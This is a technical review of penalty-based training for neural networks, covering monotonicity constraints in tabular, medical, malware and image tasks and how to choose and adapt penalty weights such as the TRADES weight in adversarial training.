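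In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues (2020) searched for pairs of inputs that violate monotonicity, added them to the training data with adjusted targets, and continued training. This resembles adversarial training, but with monotonicity violations instead of misclassifications. According to Monteiro and colleagues, the search takes a lot of computation and supports only fully connected ReLU networks. The hinge penalty works with any differentiable network and needs no search, but its effect depends on the points where it is computed during training.

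### Where the penalty applies

Gupta, Shukla and colleagues (2019), in *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility*, computed the penalty at the training inputs. This leaves the rest of the input space unconstrained, including regions that test data may reach after a distribution shift. Liu and colleagues drew points uniformly from the whole input space, but a property of high-dimensional spaces causes problems for this approach.

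In a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, the volume within distance $r$ of the centre is proportional to $r^n$, so a uniform draw lies further out than $r$ with probability $1-r^n$. For $r = 0.9$, this is 19% in two dimensions and 99.5% in fifty. In high dimensions, almost every draw therefore lands near the surface, and the interior gets almost no penalty. Similarly, in a box with 280 features, if each feature has a 90% chance of landing away from the extremes of its range, the chance that all of them do is less than one in a trillion. Real inputs also tend to occupy a thin, lower-dimensional part of the space, which uniform draws are very unlikely to hit.

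Monteiro and colleagues instead computed the penalty at mixtures of data and noise. To see why this helps, let the centre of the ball stand for a training input, draw $y$ uniformly from the ball, and take the point $x = uy$, with $u$ uniform between 0 and 1. The distance $\rho = \|y\|$ has density $n\rho^{n-1}$, and $x$ lies beyond $r$ only if $\rho > r$ and $u > r/\rho$. Therefore

$$P(\|x\| > r) = \int_r^1 \Big(1-\frac{r}{\rho}\Big)\,n\rho^{n-1}\,d\rho = 1 - \frac{nr - r^n}{n-1}$$

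for $n \ge 2$. In fifty dimensions, 49% of the mixtures lie beyond 0.5 and 8% beyond 0.9. As $n$ grows, the probability approaches $1-r$, so the points spread evenly over all distances from the centre. Monteiro and colleagues give the formula $(1-r^n)(1-r)$, which has the same limit but is wrong in low dimensions. For $n = 2$ and $r = 0.5$, it gives 0.375, while the correct value is 0.25.

Each training step combined 256 training inputs with 256 uniform random points, drew 1,024 pairs from the combined set and mixed each pair in a random proportion. About half of the pairs contained a training input and a random point, and about a quarter contained two training inputs. *Not Too Close and Not Too Far*, a 2021 workshop version of the work by Monteiro, Ahmed and colleagues, explains that mixing two training inputs fills the space between the data, while mixing training inputs with random points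 reaches towards the edges of the input space.

They compared the three choices on several datasets, using the same network and penalty weight. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, including whether they reoffended. It has 13 features, and the rule covers four of them. Blog Feedback has 280 features, of which the rule covers eight. The task there is to predict the number of comments on a blog post, which is regression, so the table gives the root-mean-square error instead of accuracy. The violation rate is the percentage of points at which at least one covered feature has a forbidden slope. All figures are averages over 20 training runs.

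| Measure | No penalty | Random points | Training points | Mixed points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, test accuracy (%) | 68.5 | 68.1 | 68.0 | 68.3 |
| COMPAS, violations at random points | 55.45 | 0.01 | 6.41 | 0.00 |
| COMPAS, violations at test inputs | 92.84 | 2.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Blog Feedback, test error | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.142 | 0.143 |
| Blog Feedback, violations at random points | 76.17 | 0.05 | 3.86 | 0.00 |
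| Blog Feedback, violations at test inputs | 76.29 | 78.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Each penalty reduced violations at the kind of points where it was applied during training. On Blog Feedback, the penalty at random points nearly eliminated violations at other random points but did not reduce them at real inputs. Under this penalty, violations at test inputs rose with the number of features, as the argument about volume predicts, from 2.16% with 13 features to 6.94% with 33 (on a set of loan records) and 78.99% with 280. The penalty at training points nearly eliminated violations at test inputs from the same distribution, so mixing matters mainly for inputs unlike the training data.

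With mixed points, test error rose by about 3% on both Blog Feedback and the loan records, and the confidence intervals do not overlap those of the unpenalised networks. Monteiro and colleagues conclude that the penalties did not significantly affect prediction, which holds for COMPAS but not for these two datasets. The increase in error is small, but these experiments show no gain in accuracy to offset it.

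The violation rate counts a slope of −0.0001 the same as a slope of −10, so the 92.84% on COMPAS does not show how often a realistic change in a feature would noticeably lower the score. A rate of zero on a finite sample also does not rule out violations at other points.

Training without a penalty can also make a network nearly monotone, but in a different sense. Wendin, Larsson and Altafini (2025), in *Computing frustration and near-monotonicity in deep neural networks*, found that pretrained image networks behave more like monotone functions than networks with the same weights in shuffled positions. However, they derived the directions of increase from the weights, so a network can be nearly monotone in this sense and still break a rule that a designer cares about, as the unpenalised COMPAS networks did at most inputs.

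### A test under covariate shift

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs while the relation between inputs and targets stays the same. Monteiro and colleagues tested the penalties under such a shift on an artificial regression task. They drew points in a low-dimensional space and multiplied them by a random matrix $A$ to produce inputs with 100 to 500 features. The target was a sum of separate functions of each feature. A fifth of these functions were increasing, and the monotonicity rule covered exactly those features, so it was true by design. For the shifted test set, the team replaced $A$ with $0.8A + 0.2A'$, where $A'$ was a new random matrix.

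The table gives the violation rate on the shifted inputs, in per cent, followed by the prediction error there.

| Features | No penalty | Random points | Training points | Mixed points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.99 / 0.107 | 3.49 / 0.117 | 0.36 / 0.115 | 0.35 / 0.114 |
| 200 | 94.96 / 0.082 | 4.62 / 0.081 | 0.58 / 0.086 | 0.44 / 0.084 |
| 400 | 96.56 / 0.087 | 11.36 / 0.093 | 0.25 / 0.089 | 0.26 / 0.088 |
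| 500 | 90.01 / 0.146 | 19.90 / 0.125 | 5.57 / 0.134 | 0.42 / 0.134 |

Applying the penalty at mixed points kept violations below 0.5% throughout. Applying it at training points did as well up to 400 features, but violations rose to 5.57% at 500. The penalty at mixed points therefore largely preserved monotonicity under a shift it was not designed for.

Prediction error did not follow the same pattern. Without the shift, every method had an error between 0.006 and 0.012, so the shift increased it roughly tenfold, with or without a penalty. The penalty at mixed points gave a slightly higher error than no penalty in three of the four settings and a lower error in the fourth, which had 500 features. In that setting, the penalty at random points had the lowest error, even though it had the most violations of the three penalties. The figures are averages over 20 runs without a measure of spread,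 so the smaller differences may be noise.

This is a favourable setting for testing the claim that monotonicity improves accuracy on new distributions, because the rule was correct and the penalty enforced it. A likely reason for the lack of benefit is that the rule fixes only the sign of a slope. The training inputs lie in a 150-dimensional subspace of the 500-dimensional feature space, so the data cannot determine how the output should change in the remaining directions. Knowing that 100 of the slopes are positive narrows the possibilities, but it does not determine the size of those slopes or give any information about the other 400 features. In the toy model, if the true score were $x_1 + x_2$, the learned score $x_1 + 2x_2$ would obey the rule but be wrong by 1 for every unit of $x_2$.

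### Groups of internal features

In images, there is rarely a reason for a class's score to consistently rise or fall as a single pixel gets brighter, so Monteiro and colleagues also tried to impose monotonicity on a network's internal features. They divided the outputs of a late layer into equal groups, one per class, and encouraged each class's score to increase with the outputs in its own group.

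For class $k$, let $O_k$ be the sum of the derivatives of that class's score with respect to everything in its group. The penalty for an example of class $y$ is

$$-\log \frac{e^{O_y/\mu}}{\sum_k e^{O_k/\mu}},$$

where $\mu$ is a constant that sets how sharply the penalty responds to differences. This is no longer a hinge. It rewards a large total slope for the right class compared with the other classes, and it can be small even if some individual slopes in the group are negative. The term "group monotonicity" therefore describes a tendency, and a low penalty does not guarantee it.

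The network trained with the penalty learned the grouping. On CIFAR-10, choosing the class whose group was most active gave 94.95% accuracy, close to the 95.64% from the network's normal output. In a network trained without the penalty, the same rule gave 16.35%, because its groups had no connection with the classes. The penalty left normal clean accuracy about the same, at 95.64% compared with 95.46% without it.

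The team then used the groups to detect anomalous inputs. One group should dominate on a normal image, so the detector flags images whose activity has high entropy, meaning it is spread over many groups. They tested the detector on adversarial images from a PGD attack and measured the probability that it ranks an attacked image as more anomalous than a clean one, where 50% is chance. This probability rose from 54.47% to 100.00% on MNIST and from 67.35% to 79.33% on CIFAR-10.

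These results depend on the attack's objective. The attack had full access to the model, but Monteiro and colleagues do not report that it was also designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could search for an image that is misclassified while a single group stays dominant. The entropy is a smooth function of the activations, so a gradient attack could include it in its objective. A perfect score against an attack that does not target the detector is weak evidence of security. Logit pairing had also looked strong until researchers used stronger attacks. The baseline is easy to beat, since it applies the group detector to networks whose groups are meaningless. A detector based on the ordinary network's confidence would have been a more informative comparison.

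### Content that an attacker can only add

Monotonicity has a more direct use in security, because some attackers can easily add content but cannot remove much. The author of a malicious program needs the harmful code to run, but can append harmless code, text or images to make the file look innocent. A spammer can pad a message with ordinary sentences. If added content can never lower the malice score, padding a flagged file cannot get it past the detector.

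Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to more than a million program files in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*. Their monotone classifier detected 62% of malware at a 1% false-alarm rate when tested on files newer than the training data. They put the loss in detection rate at about 13% compared with an unrestricted classifier, and describe it as a trade-off for security. In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) used non-negative weights for the same purpose in neural networks. They argue that the defence suits problems such as malware and spam, where changes in one direction are much easier for the attacker.

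Monotonicity can reduce accuracy because no feature's presence can count as evidence that a file is harmless. Suppose half of all files are malicious. A suspicious code pattern occurs in 80% of malicious files and 20% of harmless ones, and a well-known library occurs in 10% of malicious files and 60% of harmless ones, independently of the pattern. The most accurate detector flags files that have the pattern but lack the library. The most accurate monotone detector flags every file with the pattern, because the library's presence cannot lower the score.

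| Measure | Unrestricted detector | Monotone detector |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 80% |
| Malicious files detected | 72% | 80% |
| Harmless files flagged | 8% | 20% |
| Malicious files detected after attackers add the library | 0% | 80% |

Accuracy falls by only 2 points, but false alarms more than double, which could make the detector unusable if nearly all files are harmless. However, the attack that completely defeats the unrestricted detector has no effect on the monotone one.

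The guarantee depends on the choice of features. Adding content to a file cannot lower the number of suspicious instructions, but it can lower their share of the file. Attackers can therefore still use padding to evade a model that is monotone in the share, so designers have to restrict the inputs to features that added content cannot reduce. The guarantee also does not cover attackers who rewrite, compress or encrypt the harmful part.

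A violation rate of 0.02% at ordinary inputs may be good enough for a lender, but an attacker looks for the inputs where the rule fails. In this setting, guaranteeing monotonicity by construction or certification is better than penalising violations.

### Perturbations that come in degrees

Many perturbations have a strength, such as the amount of blur, the brightness of a signal or the time between two measurements. A designer can require the output to move in one direction as the strength $\alpha$ increases. If the perturbed input is $x(\alpha) = x + \alpha t$, the slope of the output is $\nabla f \cdot t$, and the penalty for an output that should not decrease is $\max(0, -\nabla f\cdot t)^2$, which is tangent propagation with a hinge. For a corruption that destroys evidence, the designer can require confidence in the true class never to rise with severity. An output-difference penalty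 would also penalise falls in confidence, which would push the model to stay confident after the evidence has gone.

#### Disease over time

Alzheimer's disease is irreversible, so a patient's predicted risk should not fall from one visit to the next. *Learning the Irreversible Progression Trajectory of Alzheimer's Disease* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) builds this rule into a classifier of brain-scan measurements. They point out that a classifier can put every visit on the right side of the decision boundary even when its risk score rises and falls between visits.

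The penalty compares every pair of visits by the same patient. The risk score is $w\cdot g(x) + b$, where $g(x)$ contains the network's last internal features and $w$ the weights of the final layer. The change in risk between two visits is therefore $w\cdot\Delta g$. For each pair, the penalty is the negative cosine of the angle between $w$ and $\Delta g$, multiplied by the time between the visits. The cosine has the same sign as the change in risk, but it cannot exceed 1, so inflating the scores does not lower the penalty.

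Unlike a hinge, this penalty keeps rewarding closer alignment between $\Delta g$ and $w$ after the visits are in the right order, although it does not reward a larger increase in risk. A constant classifier would receive no such reward. With a penalty weight of 0.0002, the network violated the expected order much less often than the same network without the penalty, and its accuracy was similar. The scan measurements had already been corrected for age, so the network could not infer the order of the visits from age-related changes in the brain.

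The evaluation excluded patients whose diagnosis had improved between visits, which removed the cases most likely to contradict the rule. Scans are also noisy. If one visit's measurement is too high, the best estimate of risk from the next scan alone may well be lower, even though the disease has not receded. The penalty then makes the predicted history more plausible, but the predictions match each scan somewhat less closely.

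#### A brighter fire

*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an airborne wildfire detector becomes more confident as a fire becomes brighter. The network compares two small infrared images, an earlier one without a fire and a current one that may contain one. The test adds a fire pattern $t$, scaled by a factor $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, to the current image. The detector passes if its confidence never falls below its value at $\alpha = 1$. This is weaker than full monotonicity, because confidence may rise and then fall as long as it doesn't drop below that value.

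The team placed a linear layer in front of the network to turn the single number $\alpha$ into a complete pair of images. A verification program could then search the whole range of $\alpha$ for a violation or prove that none exists. It proved the property for 1,134 of 2,011 combinations of background and fire, or 56.39%, and found a violation in each of the other 877. Refaeli and colleagues describe no monotonicity penalty in training, so the result shows that a working detector can lack this seemingly obvious property. It does not show how serious the violations are, since even a tiny fall in confidence counts as one, and the confidence may remain well above the alarm threshold.

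Each of these proofs or counterexamples took less than five minutes. A second property, that the detector should still recognise a fire under any realistic blur, involved four numbers: two for position, one for blur and one for brightness. The program could not settle 1,251 of the 2,011 cases within four hours each, so verification may be practical for a single graded quantity long before it is practical for several at once. The team is using the violations it found to guide the choice of additional training data.

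#### Brightness and contrast

A monotonicity penalty can also apply to a step that prepares the image for the classifier. Huang and Huang (2026), in *GC-ART*, trained a small network to choose a tone curve for each colour channel of an image. The curve maps every old brightness value to a new one. If it falls anywhere, some darker pixels become brighter than pixels that used to outshine them, which can destroy information. The penalty samples the curve $f$ at 32 evenly spaced brightness levels $t_j$ and averages the drops:

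$$\frac{1}{31}\sum_{j=1}^{31}\max\big(0,\,f(t_j)-f(t_{j+1})\big).$$

Huang and Huang set the penalty weight to 10 by hand. The penalty adds up the distances by which the curve falls and divides the total by 31, so even with this weight, a curve that falls by 0.1 in total adds only 0.032 to the loss. They introduce the penalty as an approximation to the integral of the curve's negative slope, but that integral would be 31 times as large.

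The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, averaged over three runs. Accuracy on the corruptions is also averaged over five severity levels. Histogram equalisation, a classical method with no trainable parameters, spreads an image's brightness values evenly over the available range.

| Preparation | Clean | Low contrast | Darkening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.23 | 46.27 | 85.87 |
| GC-ART | 92.12 | 48.45 | 87.24 |
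| Histogram equalisation | 89.81 | 89.12 | 89.72 |

GC-ART gained 2.2 points under low contrast and 1.4 under darkening. Huang and Huang report no run without the monotonicity penalty, so we don't know how much it contributed to these gains. The curves may have been mostly monotone even without the penalty, since training starts from a curve that barely changes the image.

Histogram equalisation beat GC-ART by about 41 points under low contrast and 2.5 points under darkening. It assigns each pixel a new value according to its rank in brightness, and neither corruption changes the ranks. Apart from rounding, the classifier therefore receives the same image before and after the corruption, which makes it stable by construction. However, equalisation lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points, and it suits these two corruptions unusually well. Under excessive brightness, accuracy was 82.00% with equalisation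 and 85.77% without any preparation.

#### When severity has no single order

A graded penalty assumes that a higher severity number means a stronger perturbation of the same kind. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* that this assumption can be false. They trained a monitor to recognise degraded images from an object detector's internal features, and tested it on many corruptions at five severity levels. The score is again the probability that the monitor ranks a degraded image above a clean one.

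For most corruptions, separation improved with severity or was already almost perfect at the lowest level. But for linear contrast changes, the scores at the five levels were 48%, 60%, 51%, 84% and 57%. For elastic distortion, which warps the image locally, the score fell from 93% at the lowest level to 85% at the fourth, then rose to 89%. The contrast scores may be uneven because contrast can change in two directions, so a single scale mixes two kinds of perturbation. The scores also reflect the monitor's weaknesses, so they do not directly measure how much each level damages an image.

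Combining corruptions raises a more basic difficulty, because a combination has no unique severity. For this reason, Becker and colleagues had to apply one corruption at a time when they trained a classifier to predict severity. An image with strong blur and faint noise is not obviously more or less degraded than one with faint blur and strong noise. A monotonicity penalty can safely compare two versions of an image only if one is at least as degraded as the other in every respect. With two corruptions at five levels each, a third of all pairs of combinations have no such order, and with three corruptions, 58% have none.

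## How strongly to weight the penalty

Every penalty described so far needs a weight, λ. If λ is too small, the penalty has almost no effect. If it is too large, the model becomes less accurate and training can become unstable.

### A one-parameter example

Suppose a model has a single parameter $w$, a classification loss of $(w-2)^2$ and a penalty of $w^2$. The objective is

$$(w-2)^2 + \lambda w^2.$$

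The derivative of the penalized loss, $2(w-2) + 2\lambda w$, is zero at $w = 2/(1+\lambda)$. As λ grows, the solution moves from 2, the best value for classification, towards 0, where the model's output does not depend on its input.

The weight also limits the step size of gradient descent. A step of size $\eta$ multiplies the difference between $w$ and the solution by $1 - 2\eta(1+\lambda)$. The difference shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so $\eta$ must be below $1/(1+\lambda)$.

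| λ | Solution | Step sizes must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 converges without the penalty, but with λ = 9 each step multiplies the difference between $w$ and its optimal value by −3. Starting from 2, $w$ diverges, going to −5.2 and then to 16.4.

A smaller step size prevents this, but it slows down the rest of the model. Suppose the toy model has a second parameter $v$ with a loss of $(v-2)^2$ and no penalty. When λ = 0, a step size of 0.5 brings both parameters to their solutions in one step. When λ = 9, the step size has to be below 0.1, and at 0.09 it takes 24 steps to reduce the error in $v$ to 1% of its initial value. Numerical analysts call such a problem stiff. Here $v$ could be the weight on the durable cue, which the model would learn slowly because of a heavy penalty on the brittle one. Dividing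 the whole objective by $1+\lambda$ doesn't help, because it slows $v$ by the same factor. Optimisers that scale the step separately for each parameter can help, though less so when the penalty acts on combinations of parameters.

A large weight can give poor results because the penalty biases the solution or because it makes training unstable. A smaller step size is worth trying before concluding that the weight is too large, since it fixes the instability but not the bias.

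### Why weights do not transfer between papers

The Alzheimer's classifier described earlier used a penalty weight of 0.0002, and Monteiro and colleagues used 10,000 for their monotonicity penalty. The larger weight does not imply a stronger penalty, because the scale of a penalty depends on several arbitrary choices.

The right weight depends on the distance used to compare outputs. Compared with the squared logit difference, the KL divergence needs about 24 times the weight to add the same amount to the loss for the toy pair, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence needs 80 times. The weight also depends on scaling. Measuring pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides every input derivative by 255, and so divides a squared Jacobian penalty by 65,025. Averaging a squared difference over ten logits instead of summing it divides the penalty by ten.

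The appropriate weight also depends on which layer's outputs are compared. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, compared internal features using cosine distance, which cannot exceed 2, while differences between logits are unbounded. They set the weight to 30 for a ResNet-18 and 100 for a larger network, so a weight may not carry over between networks even with the same distance measure.

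Papers also write the weight differently. Zhang and colleagues write the TRADES weight as 1/λ, so a reader who enters λ = 6 in their formula gets a weight of 1/6 instead of the intended 6. Other papers multiply the penalty by λ and the classification loss by 1 − λ, so a λ of 0.9 corresponds to a weight of 9 in the notation used here.

The size of the penalty's weighted gradient relative to the classification loss's gradient is more informative than λ. At (1, 1) in the toy model, the gradient of the classification loss has length 0.067. With λ = 0.1, the weighted gradient of the squared logit penalty has length 0.4, about six times as long. With the KL divergence as the penalty and the same λ, the weighted gradient has length 0.016, about a quarter as long.

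### The price of robustness

Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ten TRADES weights from 0.1 to 5. *ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three weights on a different network. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first experiment used a 20-step gradient attack and the second used AutoAttack, so their trends are comparable but their accuracy levels are not.

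| Weight | 2019, clean | 2019, attacked | 2026, clean | 2026, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | – | – |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 | – | – |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | – | – |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | – | – |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 84.94 | 47.51 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 | – | – |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | – | – |
| 6 | – | – | 84.21 | 49.53 |
| 9 | – | – | 82.40 | 49.88 |

As the weight grows, each point of robustness gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. In the 2019 results, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 gained 18.2 points of accuracy under attack and lost 4.3 points of clean accuracy. Going from 1 to 5 gained 6.0 points and lost 5.3, with the increase from 4 to 5 accounting for 0.4 of the gain and 1.2 of the loss. The 2026 results follow the same pattern. Raising the weight from 3 to 6 gained 2.0 points and lost 0.7, although clean accuracy at a weight of 3 varied by 1.8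 points between runs. Raising it from 6 to 9 gained 0.35 points and lost 1.8.

The best weight depends on how much clean accuracy the designer is willing to give up. If clean accuracy and accuracy under attack count equally, the best weight in the 2019 experiment is 3, but the sum of the two varies by less than 0.4 points between weights of 2 and 4. The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the task. On MNIST, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under attack by 4.6 points and reduced clean accuracy by only 0.25 points.

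Since 2019, researchers have mostly used similar values. *SORA* (2026) uses 6, as Zhang and colleagues recommended for CIFAR-10, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses 5. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports that the best weight is around 6 to 8, judged by robustness alone. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) instead uses 1, on the grounds that tuning the weight for TRADES would be unfair when ordinary adversarial training has no weight to tune. This makes the tuning effort equal, but in Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, TRADES was much less robust with a weight of 1 than with 6.

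The penalty weight can change which method appears better. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, ordinary adversarial training scored 49.12% under AutoAttack, higher than TRADES with a weight of 3 but lower than TRADES with a weight of 6.

Penalties on other scales show the same trade-off at much larger weights. In *D2R* (2025), which combines two penalties, raising the weight of the first from 20 to 30 increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.52% to 53.87% but lowered clean accuracy from 86.48% to 85.87%. These figures contradict the claim in the accompanying text that both accuracies rise with this weight.

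### Collapse

If the penalty's weight is large enough, a network can collapse and give nearly the same output for every input. In the one-parameter example, $w$ approaches 0 as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches it, because the penalty $w^2$ is almost flat near 0. If the penalty is $|w|$ instead, the solution is $2 - \lambda/2$ up to $\lambda = 4$ and exactly 0 for larger $\lambda$. An unsquared distance can therefore cause complete collapse at a finite weight, while a squared distance shrinks the output gradually.

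Collapse can be detected from the classification loss, but not from a low penalty. For ten equally common classes, a constant classifier has a loss of at least $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ and an accuracy of 10%. In *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) counted a CIFAR-10 network as collapsed if its validation error reached 80%, which is close to the 90% error of a constant classifier. Their threshold was 48% for choices between two options, where guessing gives an error of 50%.

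Such limits only catch nearly complete failures. Jin and Rinard's network trained with the output-difference penalty alone had an error of about 65% and would have passed. The TRADES networks in the table above are far from collapse, even at a weight of 9.

### Conflicting gradients

Two gradients conflict if their dot product is negative, in which case a small gradient descent step on one loss raises the other. At (1, 1) in the toy model, the classification gradient is (−0.047, −0.047) and the gradient of the squared logit penalty is (0, 4), so the cosine of the angle between them is −0.71. With λ = 0.1, a small gradient descent step on the total objective lowers that objective but raises the classification loss.

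Waseda and colleagues compared the penalty's gradient with the classification gradient in adversarially trained networks, using a penalty on the cosine distance between the internal features of clean and attacked images. The cosine similarity between the two gradients stayed near zero during training, and the gradients conflicted on more than 40% of parameters. If that figure counts individual parameters, it is not surprising, because two unrelated gradients would have opposite signs on about half of them.

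Much of the conflict came from the half of the penalty that moves the clean image's features towards those of the attacked image. Minimising only that half produced strong conflict. A stop-gradient on the clean features removes that half. The researchers also tried giving clean and attacked images separate batch normalisation, which rescales internal features using the average and spread of the current batch. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with accuracy in per cent.

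| Change to training | Clean | AutoAttack | Cosine between gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.93 | 46.50 | 0.06 |
| Stop-gradient | 82.47 | 45.21 | 0.68 |
| Separate normalisation | 84.35 | 47.96 | 0.14 |
| Both | 85.51 | 49.30 | 0.59 |

Using the stop-gradient alone made the gradients agree much better but lowered both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Separate normalisation hardly changed the agreement and raised both accuracies. The stop-gradient helped once normalisation was separate, and on CIFAR-100 it raised clean accuracy by about 5 points and barely changed accuracy under attack. So agreement between gradients is a poor predictor of accuracy on its own.

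Gradient conflict at the end of training may simply mean that the model has reached the compromise set by λ, so it is not always a fault. At any minimum of the combined objective, the classification gradient and the weighted penalty gradient add up to zero, so they point in exactly opposite directions unless both are zero. In the one-parameter example with λ = 1, they are −2 and 2 at the solution.

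Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, studied a related conflict between the classification losses on clean and attacked images. They measured the conflict by multiplying the lengths of the two losses' gradients by one minus the cosine of the angle between them. In a linear classifier of handwritten ones and twos, this measure grew roughly in proportion to the square of the permitted attack size, while accuracy fell on both clean and attacked images. However, larger attacks make the task harder regardless of conflict, so this does not show that conflict caused the loss of accuracy.

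### Weights that adjust themselves

Xue and colleagues replace the fixed weight with a target for the cosine between the update and the clean gradient. If the attacked gradient's cosine with the clean gradient is below the target, they add just enough of the clean gradient to reach it. With gradients of equal length and a target of 0.8, they add 0.65 times the clean gradient when the cosine is 0.5, and 1.65 times when it is −0.5. If the cosine already meets the target, they update with the clean gradient alone. They report better trade-offs than with fixed weights. They also say the rule keeps training from getting stuck when the two gradients are exactly opposed, but by their formula the update is still zero in that case.

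Another approach keeps the penalty's gradient at a fixed ratio $r$ to the classification gradient by resetting λ at every step to $r\,\|\nabla L_0\|/\|\nabla R\|$. This removes the dependence on units but can greatly change the solution. In the one-parameter example, the total gradient for $w$ between 0 and 2 becomes $2(w-2)(1-r)$. If $r$ is below 1, $w$ moves to 2 as if there were no penalty. If $r$ is above 1, it moves to 0, and if $r$ equals 1, it stays where it started. With many parameters, the effect is less extreme because the two gradients rarely lie on one line, but the ratio still does not correspond to any fixed objective.

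Ye and colleagues choose new weights for every batch. They compute one gradient on clean images, one on attacked images, and one on attacked images with the network's parameters also slightly perturbed. They try a small step along each, measure how it changes the gap between the true class's logit and the highest other logit on the attacked images, and solve for the best combination. The three coefficients must add to 1, and a radius $R$ limits the length of the coefficient vector. In most batches, the clean gradient's coefficient was negative.

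The user must still choose a trade-off, now by setting $R$. Raising $R$ from 0.8 to 1.2 on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy from 83.75% to 79.77%. Accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack rose from 56.51% to 59.23%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 51.25% to 49.96%. Because the method picks its coefficients using gradient-attacked images, a large $R$ may fit the network to that kind of attack.

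#### Constraints with multipliers

A designer can also set a limit on the penalty and let training find the weight. The problem is then to minimise $L_0$ subject to $R \le c$. In the one-parameter example, requiring $w^2 \le c$ for a limit below 4 gives $w = \sqrt{c}$, the same solution as a penalty with

$$\lambda = \frac{2}{\sqrt{c}} - 1.$$

A limit of 1 corresponds to λ = 1 and a limit of 0.04 to λ = 9. In practice, training starts with some λ and alternates between updating the model and updating the weight by

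$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \rho\,(R - c)\big),$$

where $\rho$ is a small step size. The weight, now called a multiplier, rises while the penalty exceeds the limit and falls once it is below. Robey, Chamon and colleagues apply constrained learning to adversarial robustness in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (2021).

A limit is easier to interpret than a weight. "An average KL divergence of at most 0.05" means the same for two networks even if they need very different weights to achieve it. But the designer still has to choose the limit, and a stability limit close to zero leads to collapse just as a huge weight does. For a monotonicity penalty, a limit near zero is safe if the rule is true, but it should not be exactly zero, because the multiplier would then keep growing as long as any violation remained. In neural networks, whose losses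 are not convex, the multiplier can also oscillate, and limits and weights may not correspond exactly.

### Searching for the weight

Most researchers train with several weights and keep the best. This can mislead when results vary between runs, as in an experiment by Salim, Yu and Zhao (2025), in *DIM*. They predicted the number of ride-hailing trips between districts of Chicago, using a penalty meant to make the prediction rise with features such as employment density. Their list of symbols includes an adaptive penalty weight, but their experiments used fixed weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. For the simplest network and one commuting feature, the mean squared errors at these weights were 14.4, 12.3, 21.0, 20.0, 20.4 and 14.1. The errors don't change smoothly with the weight, so much of the variation is probably noise.

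Salim and colleagues tested four networks on five features and reported the best of five non-zero weights for each combination. The best weight lowered the error in 19 of the 20 combinations, although they say it did so in all of them. If the penalty had no effect and the six errors for each combination were independent draws from the same distribution, the best of the five penalised runs would still beat the unpenalised one five times out of six. Of all 100 penalised runs, 56 beat their baseline. Two of the networks account for 42 of these, from 50 runs, and the other two for 14, also from 50. Each network has a single baseline run that serves all five features, so an unusually good or bad baseline could explain this difference between networks. They also appear to have chosen the weight on the same 20% of the data that they used to report the error, which makes the gains look larger than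 they are.

The penalty can fail to penalise predictions that decrease as the feature rises. It fits a straight line to the predictions as a function of the feature, sorts the predictions in ascending order and penalises increases smaller than the line implies. If the predictions decrease perfectly linearly, sorting them reverses the order of the feature values, so every increase matches the line and the penalty is zero. Any gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that monotonicity helps.

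#### Tuning several methods together

Hanselle and colleagues combined several methods in one training procedure and searched over their strengths jointly. The methods include random input noise, Mixup (training on blends of two examples and their labels), worst-case perturbations, label smoothing (training towards slightly less confident labels) and extra emphasis on examples with a high loss. The search has no explicit λ, but the noise levels and attack sizes it covers can play the same role. Input noise, for example, acts like a derivative penalty weighted by the noise variance.

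Their analysis of linear regression shows why tuning the noise penalty and Mixup separately can fail. Mixup alone does not change the solution, but blending the examples before adding noise multiplies the penalty's effective weight by $1/(1-2c)$, where $c$ is the average of $m(1-m)$ and $m$ is the blending proportion. If $m$ is uniform between 0 and 1, then $c = 1/6$ and the factor is 1.5. A weight chosen without Mixup would therefore be 50% too strong when Mixup is added.

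### Which validation data to use

Searching for a weight requires validation data, usually held out from the training distribution. In the one-parameter example, suppose the loss on new data from the training distribution is also $(w-2)^2$, but under a shift it becomes $(w-1)^2$. Validating on held-out data would give λ = 0, while validating on shifted data would give λ = 1. Validating on held-out data can still give a positive weight if the model overfits. If the best $w$ for new data from the training distribution were 1.8, the result would be λ = 0.11, which corrects for overfitting but not for the shift.

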